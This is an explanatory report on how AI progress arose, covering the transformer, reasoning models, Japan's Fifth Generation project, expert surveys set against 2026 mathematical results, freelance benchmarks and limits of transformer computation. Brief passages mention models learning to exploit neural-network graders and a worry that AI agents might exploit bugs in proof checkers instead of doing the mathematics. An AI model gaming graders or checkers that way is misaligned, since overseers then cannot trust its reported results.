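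The base version of the transformer beat every earlier system at translating English to German, including those that combined several models, and took about a twenty-third as much computation to train as the best of them. On English to French, the base version did worse than its rivals, and only the large version set a record. Training on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips took 12 hours for the base version and three and a half days for the large one. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each. This method counts the time chips sit idle, so some of the transformer's advantage in the table comes from keeping them busy.

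The transformer used several recent techniques. The Adam rule for adjusting weights dates from 2014, the shortcut connections that let training signals pass through many layers from 2015, and the rescaling step called layer normalization from 2016. A stack of attention layers probably would not have trained well without them. Hardware had not been the obstacle. AlexNet's two gaming cards could have done the 3.3 x 10^18 operations needed to train the base transformer in about twelve days, if the model had fitted in their memory. The training data were already three years old.

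Other groups were also trying to get rid of recurrence. Three designs that Vaswani and colleagues discuss, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions to process all positions in parallel. But in those designs, linking two words took more operations the further apart they were. If nobody had thought of the transformer in 2017, language modelling would probably have moved to another parallel design, perhaps a worse one.

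Parallel training mattered more as developers scaled up. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT applied the transformer to general text. Gundlach's team later found that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so the translation results may have shown only a small part of that advantage.

Attention compares every pair of positions, so the arithmetic this design needs grows quickly with the length of the text. By Vaswani's formulas, with lists of 512 numbers per token, an attention layer needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but almost 200 times as much for a 100,000-token passage. This mattered little when the task was translating sentences, but it has since become a main reason for seeking a successor.

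### Reasoning models

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. If it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, it does more arithmetic and can build on what it has written. In 2022 researchers found that large models solved more problems when they were simply asked to write out these steps.

Choosing the most common answer from many attempts also helped. Google's Minerva, for example, improved its score on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6 to 50.3 percent this way, though the gains levelled off before 100 attempts (Stanford lecture slides, 2026).

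OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, won most people over. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), it solved 74 percent of the problems on that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o solved 12 percent, or 9 percent according to the announcement's appendix. The accuracy of o1 rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer.

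OpenAI didn't publish the method. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought the company had trained o1 on human examples of step-by-step reasoning. According to *o1: A Technical Primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reinforcement learning made the model better at exploring possibilities in its own writing, without an explicit search algorithm of the kind used in Go programs. The post calls this the simplest possible way to add search to a language model.

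The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working recipe four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a transformer they already had, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained an experimental version called R1-Zero:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, in mathematics, programming or logic, and collect 16 attempts.
2. Use fixed rules to reward attempts that reach the right answer and keep to the required format.
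3. Compare each attempt's reward r with the rest of its group by computing (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward for format is ignored, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

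Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, without any human examples of reasoning. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers. DeepSeek's researchers doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, and accuracy jumped. During training, the model also started writing "wait" far more often as it rechecked its work, which the researchers called an "aha moment" both for the model and for themselves.

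The starting score of 15.6 percent helps explain why this didn't happen years earlier. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and pretraining a base model this good took large amounts of compute and data. Part of the researchers' contribution was to avoid using neural networks to grade reasoning problems, because models learn to exploit such graders, and to skip the usual stage of training the model to imitate human answers.

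DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI had succeeded. Even so, a gap of four months suggests that the necessary pieces were widely available and that OpenAI's lead did not depend on an idea that was hard to rediscover.

### The Fifth Generation project

Logic programming is based on a theory of deduction. A programmer writes facts and rules in formal logic, and the computer answers questions by working out what follows from them. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a national project to build a new kind of computer for logic programming. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the aim as a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands.

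The Fifth Generation Computer project lasted eleven years and cost about 54 billion yen (Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts a nearly identical sum to $417 million. The technical target was a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second.

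Tärnlund wrote in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the machines reached about 100 million inferences per second and that the project had more than met its target, though the inferences counted may not have been quite the original unit. The engineers also solved a conceptual problem. Prolog, the logic language they started with, could not express processes running side by side, so Kazunori Ueda designed a new language that could.

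The project's applications were disappointing. Shapiro (1992), whose own work had influenced the project, concluded that they showed the practicality of the approach "but not its conclusive superiority". He blamed the short time left for applications. More importantly, he thought, researchers had built them in an artificial setting, away from anyone who needed them. Shapiro was sympathetic to the project. At its evaluation workshop, one logic programmer after another praised it in front of two ministry officials, which he compared to psychological warfare.

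People disagreed about whether the hardware was at fault. Most speakers at that workshop thought the software mattered more than the machines, and some thought building the machines had been a mistake. The *ICOT Evaluation Report*, by a researcher who had worked at the project's institute, records that most foreign researchers praised the vision and regretted that the hardware was not commercially competitive. A 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, emphasised that the computer industry had moved in another direction.

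Slow or unpopular machines do not seem to have been the main problem, because later computers have not fixed it. An ordinary desktop can now run Prolog at tens of millions of inferences per second on a single core, so a few cores match the project's prototype. Logic programming has found uses, but nobody has turned it into a machine that thinks and talks. Someone still has to write down the facts and rules, which faster deduction does not supply.

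The project therefore supports the view that hardware can't make up for something missing from an approach. It gives less support to the view that AI must wait for a theory of deduction, since the project had one from the start. Its goal was also poorly defined. John McCarthy, in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), complained that the project's central phrase, "knowledge information processing", was vague.

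### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. On this account, hardware determines when an idea becomes practical and also influences which ideas researchers pursue.

The transformer's design provides direct evidence of this. Vaswani and colleagues considered two common ways to score how relevant one token is to another. Both need similar amounts of computation in theory, but the team chose the one that reduces to matrix multiplication, for which programmers had already written very fast code.

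Hardware can also hold an idea back, as may have happened with capsule networks. Their designers wanted to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which are poor at recognising rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their unusual operations make them very slow on chips built for matrix multiplication. Hooker treats this as a warning that researchers may be missing other ideas too. It is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, as Hooker admits, and capsule networks might have failed on any chip.

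The economics of chip development lead chip makers to design for methods already in use. By Hooker's figures from 2020, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry, that chips tuned for transformers could hold back text diffusion, a method that produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it.

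Researchers have some influence on hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which would also help create a market for them. That can work if funding continues. The maker of the Connection Machine, an unconventional parallel computer of the 1980s, went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out.

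The 4.3-fold yearly rise in training compute is therefore mostly a rise in the capacity to multiply matrices. A method that needs other operations has much less hardware available to it. But the available hardware can't fully explain which methods succeed. Logic programming lost out to other methods even though Japan had machines designed especially for it.

### Do data sets matter more than algorithms?

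In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that the bottleneck in AI had been data rather than algorithms. His essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, dates the key algorithm and the key data set behind each of six well-known advances.

| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the data set |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
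| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Same year |
| IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet at recognising objects, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were on average about 18 years old and the data sets less than three. But six cases picked from the most publicised advances are a small and unrepresentative sample, and some of the dates depend on judgement. Watson's main source, Wikipedia, is dated to an update the year before, though it had existed since 2001. People also tend to assemble a data set once they have a method that can use it, so the lack of one may not have caused the delay. The comparison also omits hardware, which contributed at least as much to Deep Blue's victory as a collection of old games did.

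The transformer, which arrived a year later, reversed the pattern, with a new algorithm trained on translation data from 2014. Wissner-Gross had suggested that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to pass human exams within a few years. Machines did learn to pass them, but with a new architecture and far more compute. Data was clearly a bottleneck for AlexNet, but the six cases don't show that it usually is.

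### How much depended on a single insight

The transformer best fits the picture of a change that came from a sudden insight. "Attention Is All You Need" credits one person, Jakob Uszkoreit, with proposing to replace recurrence with attention. It also credits colleagues with designing and testing countless variants. The insight would have been hard to use a few years earlier, because the final design uses many parts that other people had only recently invented.

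AlexNet came from an old idea, a few small fixes and a large increase in scale. The main discovery behind reasoning models was that a simple recipe works if the base model is good enough. Researchers could find this out only by trying the recipe on a large model. None of the three successes came from a new theory of deduction or decision-making.

Three successes and one failure are a biased sample, though. Researchers write histories of ideas that succeeded, and most failed ideas leave little more than a few old papers. Suppose there were 200 promising ideas in 1989, and five of them succeeded once computers were fast enough. A history of those five would suggest that good ideas only need faster hardware, although the other 195 failed even after computers improved. It is also easy to name what was missing once somebody has supplied it.

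With that caution, the cases suggest some conditions to check when someone proposes a new method:

- It clearly beats a well-tuned version of the current method on a task that people already measure, in an experiment that researchers can afford. AlexNet needed two gaming cards and the transformer one machine. Logic programming never had such a result.
- It runs efficiently on chips that people can buy in large numbers.
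- Its results keep improving as developers add compute.
- Enough data exists to train it, or a cheap and reliable way to check its answers.
- Other groups can reproduce it with ordinary tools. DeepSeek could do this with reasoning models, whereas the Fifth Generation software ran properly only on the project's own machines.

In 1989 convolutional networks lacked suitable chips and enough data, and they needed another 23 years. A new method that lacks both today may just be early. Failing to improve with scale on suitable hardware is a worse sign, because waiting for better computers won't fix it.

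## Expert judgement on missing breakthroughs, set against results

In early 2025, about three quarters of the AI researchers who answered a large survey doubted that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. By the end of 2026, AI models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician guiding the work, and settled the invariant subspace problem. AI agents had also gone from completing 2.5 percent of a set of paid freelance projects to completing 41.3 percent.

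The mathematical results came decades earlier than surveyed researchers had expected. They have much less bearing on the complaints that AI systems generalise poorly, learn little on the job or don't understand the physical world, because a proof doesn't test any of these.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The best-known survey is in the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Its panel of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics, including AGI, and the association also polled the wider field. In that poll, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

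TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* described this as a view about adding computing power and data to current models. The survey question covers all current approaches, not only language models, but it covers only scaling them up. The field also advances through better methods, which keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI to come from ordinary refinement, without a paradigm shift. The 76 percent is therefore not the share who think AGI needs a breakthrough, although people often quote it that way.

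According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 475 people took part, 67 percent of them from academia and 53 percent from North America. A forum post by Teun van der Weij adds that only 19 percent worked at companies. These accounts give no response rate, so we can't tell how far respondents differ from those who didn't answer. Few academics can run large experiments or use unreleased models, so they may also see the question differently from people in the leading laboratories, but they have less money at stake in the answer.

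The panel's chapters are more specific about what is missing. The Decoder lists long-term planning, continual learning (learning that continues after training ends), a structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Such a list is more useful than a percentage because later results can show that an item was wrong.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone with a recent paper at six top venues, and 2,778 people replied, about 15 percent. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves.

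The average forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The survey a year earlier, in 2022, had 738 respondents and put the 50 percent date at 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer between the two surveys.

The wording of the question moved the forecast even more. AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the averaged forecast didn't give full automation of occupations a 50 percent chance until 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Since rephrasing the question changed the answer this much, the researchers probably don't have a worked-out model of what AGI requires.

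The 2023 survey also asked about particular achievements, so some of the answers can be checked. One achievement was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening within about 27 years, by around 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

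The respondents were the right people to ask, but their forecasts were off by more than twenty years for the kind of work where a machine's success is easiest to judge. Their dates for vaguer goals deserve no more trust, and could be too early or too late.

Self-reports can be wrong on much simpler questions too. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, studied how AI tools affected the time people spent on tasks. Participants overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points on average, even though they were judging work they had just done themselves (METR, 2026).

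### Half the hardware or half the ideas

AI Impacts asked researchers a question close to the claim about hardware and concepts, namely how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with less of a single input. The inputs were researcher effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and progress in algorithms. For hardware, the 2016 version had researchers suppose that computing costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, roughly half as far on a logarithmic scale. For algorithms, AI Impacts suggested imagining that conceptual insights had come half as often.

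Respondents generally thought that losing half of any one input would have reduced progress considerably. That fits the results of training experiments, in which much of the gain came from having both the transformer and the hardware to scale it up. It conflicts with the view that hardware is ahead and a lack of ideas is holding progress back, because in that case slower hardware would have reduced progress very little.

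The answers are hard to use for more than this because the inputs depend on each other. With slower hardware, researchers would also have run fewer experiments and had fewer insights. Two of the inputs, labour and compute for experiments, could matter almost equally. Under the exponents assumed in Tadepalli's model of research, halving labour would slow software progress by about 32 percent, and halving compute for experiments by about 27 percent.

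Other surveys asked about more compute instead of less. In 2019 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts how unlimited computing power would affect progress, and most predicted a speedup of at least 50 percent. More recently, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about a future in which AI helps with their work. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. People who design new methods therefore tend to describe a shortage of compute, at least when they think about their own projects.

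### What prominent researchers say is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks the missing piece is generalisation. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, this time with very large computers. He compared current models to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice. Another student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career, he said. On this view, models look stronger on tests than in ordinary work because their developers have in effect drilled them for the tests.

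Yann LeCun, who built the early convolutional networks for reading digits, says that the missing piece is a world model. This part of the system predicts what would happen next if it took a given action in the present situation, so that the system can compare actions before choosing one. LeCun doubts that a system can learn a world model from text. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because the teenager already knows how objects move.

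Richard Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* for general methods that use ever more computation, told Patel in September 2025 that large language models were a dead end. He still supports such methods but thinks developers are scaling the wrong thing. His objection is that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next rather than learning from the results of its own actions, as an animal does. He argues that a model trained on text has no goal in the world, gets no feedback when it is wrong, and stops learning when people start using it.

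Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, names continual learning and memory as missing, and has said that one or two more innovations might be needed. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that he expected AGI within two to three years and defined it as the full range of human cognitive abilities. It is therefore possible to think that AGI needs a breakthrough and is also close. Hassabis treats the missing ideas as something a well-funded laboratory finds on schedule, which is not what people usually mean by waiting for an "aha" moment.

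Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known defender of the view that present methods are enough. In a February 2026 interview, also with Patel, Amodei said he still held a hypothesis from 2017 that compute, plenty of varied data, long enough training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale matter much more than clever techniques. He thought continual learning might not be a barrier, because a model can learn a good deal from a long enough text in its prompt. Pachocki similarly holds that most newer techniques harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

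All of these people have a stake in the answer. Sutskever and LeCun each run a company built on the idea that the large laboratories are missing something. Amodei's company needs investors to believe that more chips will produce more intelligence. Sutton has argued for reinforcement learning throughout his career. None of this makes them wrong, and people often start such companies because they already hold the belief. But their opinions aren't independent measurements, whether they agree or disagree.

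Patel's change of mind carries a little more weight because Patel had publicly argued the other side. In 2025 Patel wrote that the lack of continual learning was a huge obstacle, and compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by handing each new pupil written notes on what the last one did wrong. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel forecast that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, much sooner than Patel had previously expected. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Nobody had publicly solved continual learning in the meantime, but Patel had come to think that the lack of it mattered less.

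### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains his conjecture that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. If the conjecture is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to a given size is always close to the actual count. There are about 2.2 x 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the estimate would be off by at most about 18 billion, or one part in 100 million.

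On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and it came with a short note but no paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

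1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he had just written one of the two. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. These checks also address the problem of interested parties, since anyone who distrusts Anthropic can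 run them.

Alpöge's account gives some idea of who contributed what. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution many times over. A polynomial can't have more zeros, counted with repetition, than its degree, so

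number of solutions ≤ degree / number of repetitions

Repeated zeros are difficult to handle because they involve derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge found a simplified setting that combined two ideas, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed replacing the repetitions with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain had to be about √X steps long, a suggestion that Alpöge thought would astonish mathematicians. He credits Claude with technical mastery of areas he didn't know well. The whole effort took about six weeks.

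This was a collaboration, so we can't say whether Claude would have found the proof alone. It is still strong evidence, because people had named the Riemann Hypothesis as the warning sign for decades. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that earlier successes might have come from AI solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. That explanation doesn't apply to a problem named in advance. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

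Informed people had been wrong only months earlier. In August an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of the function's zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis, and did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That may well have been true, but it gave little indication of what would happen over the next three months.

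### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator maps each point of a space to a point in the same space while preserving addition and scaling. Rotating a ball, for example, leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator leaves at least one line in place. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar holds for bounded operators on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts a long history of partial results and failed attempts, including a proof that two specialists announced in 2013 and withdrew after somebody found a gap.

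The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that constructs an operator whose only closed invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. An internal research model had found the argument on 14 November, and researchers at the company then confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation.

The construction starts from operators on finite-dimensional spaces that give zero when applied enough times. It extends them to larger and larger spaces and takes the limit. Claude had read a construction in OpenAI's October result on a more modest problem. OpenAI's version keeps its building blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. That can't work for the full problem, because the set of points such a projection produces is itself an invariant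 subspace. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations. This step was new but, like most steps in mathematics, a short one from recent work.

A Lean version accompanies the paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras cautions that no machine can check that a formal statement means what its authors intend, and that the formal argument differs slightly from the written one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addressed the first concern, which is the more important, by unfolding every definition in the Lean statement. It found that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces for which mathematicians have known counterexamples since the 1980s. Three independent checkers accepted the proof.

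### What outsiders know about the systems

Anthropic has published these proofs but not the architecture, training or computing budget of the models that found them, so outsiders can't rule out that a new method inside the company made the difference. Still, a few facts suggest gradual improvement. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge had already used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem. Further successes followed every few weeks at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which doesn't fit a single secret invention at one company.

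Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a team of Claude agents assigned to translate a known proof into Lean. The agents worked in parallel for 11 days, writing intermediate statements, checking each other's statements and proving them. They produced 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

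The AAAI panel listed long-term planning and memory among the things current systems lack. The agents' eleven days of organised work on one goal are hard to reconcile with a lack of long-term planning, at least in mathematics. The agents may also have worked around their lack of memory. Once Lean accepts a theorem, any agent can use it later without remembering the proof, so the growing library serves as a memory outside the model. Most other work has no comparable way to verify earlier conclusions.

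### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on work that people had paid for. They collected 240 freelance projects in areas such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis, each with its brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

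The best agent at the time succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Typical failures included unusable files, unfinished work and poor quality. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The sixteenfold rise in about a year counts against reading the 2.5 percent as a sign that such work needed a conceptual breakthrough. The remaining 59 percent is also less damning than it may look, because the projects cover many trades and few people could do good work in all of them. But the index leaves out much of what makes freelance work hard, since the brief is already written and there is no client to question or disappoint. It also hardly measures the ability to decide what to make in the first place, which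 is closer to what the original claim meant by decision-making.

### Tasks with and without a checker

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they aren't claiming that open-ended work has stalled. It seems clear enough that the gap exists, since models can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at more than half of the freelance projects. But it is hard to show that the gap is growing, because the two kinds of task have no common scale.

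Reinforcement learning offers an obvious explanation. Lean can check a proof with very little computation, and it reliably rejects plausible mistakes. A developer can therefore let a model make enormous numbers of attempts and reinforce the ones that work. A floor plan or an advertisement needs a human judge, or a neural network in place of one, and models learn to exploit such networks. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction after the Riemann proof, but found it alarming. He thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that includes much of the work of improving AI.

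Sutskever's diagnosis suggests a different explanation, that models are worse than people at applying what they learn in one kind of work to another. A person who has learned to be careful in mathematics carries at least some of that care into other work. If models did too, training on proofs would improve their floor plans, and the lack of a grader for floor plans would matter less.

If the problem is grading, open-ended performance should rise wherever developers find a decent way to score the work, without a change of architecture. If the problem is generalisation, each new kind of work will need its own training, and models will stay weak at anything unfamiliar until somebody finds a better way for them to learn. The rise in the Remote Labor Index doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody outside the companies knows how much the newer models trained on similar projects.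 Testing the models on types of work outside their training would be more informative.

### Reasoning well without a theory of reasoning

AI systems now reason well in mathematics by any ordinary standard, but no one yet knows why they do.

The proof checker Lean implements logicians' theory of valid proof, but nobody has written down how to find a proof worth checking. Claude's ability to find such proofs lies in its weights, and no one at Anthropic put it there by writing rules. Scaling laws don't explain this ability, since they predict a model's loss but not which theorems it will prove. With a theory of why these models reason, Anthropic could have worked out in August how close its model was to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and forecasters in November wouldn't have been wrong by nine years.

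Before the proofs appeared, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, complained that the investment in scaling had seemed misplaced to him because it was "unaccompanied by any comparable efforts to understand what was going on". The proofs make the investment look better as a way of getting results, but they don't address his point about understanding. McCarthy had allowed that learning systems might succeed without such understanding, and they have now done so in deduction.

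People may not understand the result either. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge first said more than 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke.) Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»*, summarises an essay by the journalist Jordana Cepelewicz, who thinks mathematicians may turn from solving problems to interpreting correct but opaque answers. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly. A specialist could read the invariant subspace paper in an afternoon, so opacity isn't inevitable.

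### Which judgements still stand

| Judgement | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of AI solving a problem like a Millennium Prize problem takes about 27 years (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Overtaken after three years |
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI) | 2025 | Open, since progress has also come from better methods |
| Current systems struggle with long-term planning (AAAI) | 2025 | Overtaken in formal mathematics, weaker elsewhere |
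| Models generalise much worse than people (Sutskever) | 2025 | Standing, though freelance results have improved quickly |
| Systems need to learn from experience after training (Sutton, Hassabis) | 2025–2026 | Standing as a description; its importance is in doubt |
| Systems need a model of the physical world (LeCun) | Before and during 2026 | Untouched by proofs, and barely tested by freelance work done on a computer |

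The year's results strengthened Amodei's position the most, but they do not confirm it. Solving the hardest problems in one field is not the same as doing the full range of cognitive work, and only Amodei's own company knows which new techniques went into the models.

Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The proofs don't show whether a system could pass this test. Claude and Alpöge began with a statement that Riemann had written down in 1859, but a system trained on the physics of 1911 would have to work out for itself what to prove.

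## Trials of possible successors to the transformer

No design has yet displaced the transformer the way the transformer displaced the LSTM. The closest challengers keep some attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. At 7 billion parameters, one such hybrid matched a comparable transformer after training on 35 to 49 percent less text. Other candidates, most of which still contain a transformer, keep adjusting their weights while they run, run a small network many times on one puzzle, or predict something other than the next token.

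### What a transformer can compute in one pass

If somebody keeps swapping pairs of cups in a row of five, working out where each cup ends up requires state tracking. So does following a chess game or the variables in a program. The order of the swaps matters, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that a transformer of fixed depth can therefore solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC0, which circuits with a constant number of layers can solve. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no single transformer can track the cups through series of swaps of every length. Complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but Merrill and colleagues treat this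 as a conjecture.

The limit also concerns very long inputs. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and process 1,024 swaps in ten rounds, so dozens of layers are more than enough in principle. The network may not learn this method in training, though. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on the task, written as short programs that swap variables, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the programs got longer.

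Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to look up the last order and apply the next swap. Each written token goes back in as input, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the answer. Earlier proofs established that a transformer with enough written steps is Turing complete, meaning it can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. Blank tokens don't remove the limit, because the model does all the extra arithmetic they add in parallel, and the result stays within TC0.

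Fixed weights don't impose a comparable limit. A computer's processor never changes, yet it can run programs that learn, and a Turing-complete transformer could likewise run a learning procedure in the text it writes. The practical obstacles are that attention has to search all the earlier text for every new token, and that whatever the model worked out disappears with the text unless something outside the model stores it.

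| Limit | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| A transformer of fixed depth can't track state over every length in one pass | Proved, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| A recurrent network with a fixed-size memory can't recall items from lists of every length | Proved outright |
| Attention gets expensive on long texts | Practical |
| A model with fixed weights doesn't retain what it learns in use | Practical |

The limit on recurrent networks is the easiest to prove. Their memory holds a fixed number of bits, so it cannot store a list long enough to contain more.

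### Recurrent layers and hybrids

State-space models such as Mamba, and linear-attention models such as DeltaNet, bring back the LSTM's fixed-size memory in a form that suits parallel chips. Merrill and colleagues used a version called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory S is a table of numbers, which it updates at each token by

S_new = α·S·(I − 2β·k·kᵀ) + v·kᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. In words:

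1. Compute three lists of numbers from the current token: a key k, which acts as a label, a value v to store under it, and a query q.
2. Multiply the memory by α, a number between 0 and 1, so that old content fades.
3. Erase or reverse what the memory holds under the label k. The number β, also between 0 and 1, sets how far this goes.
4. Add v to the memory under the label k.
5. Output S_new·q, which is roughly what the memory holds under labels similar to q.

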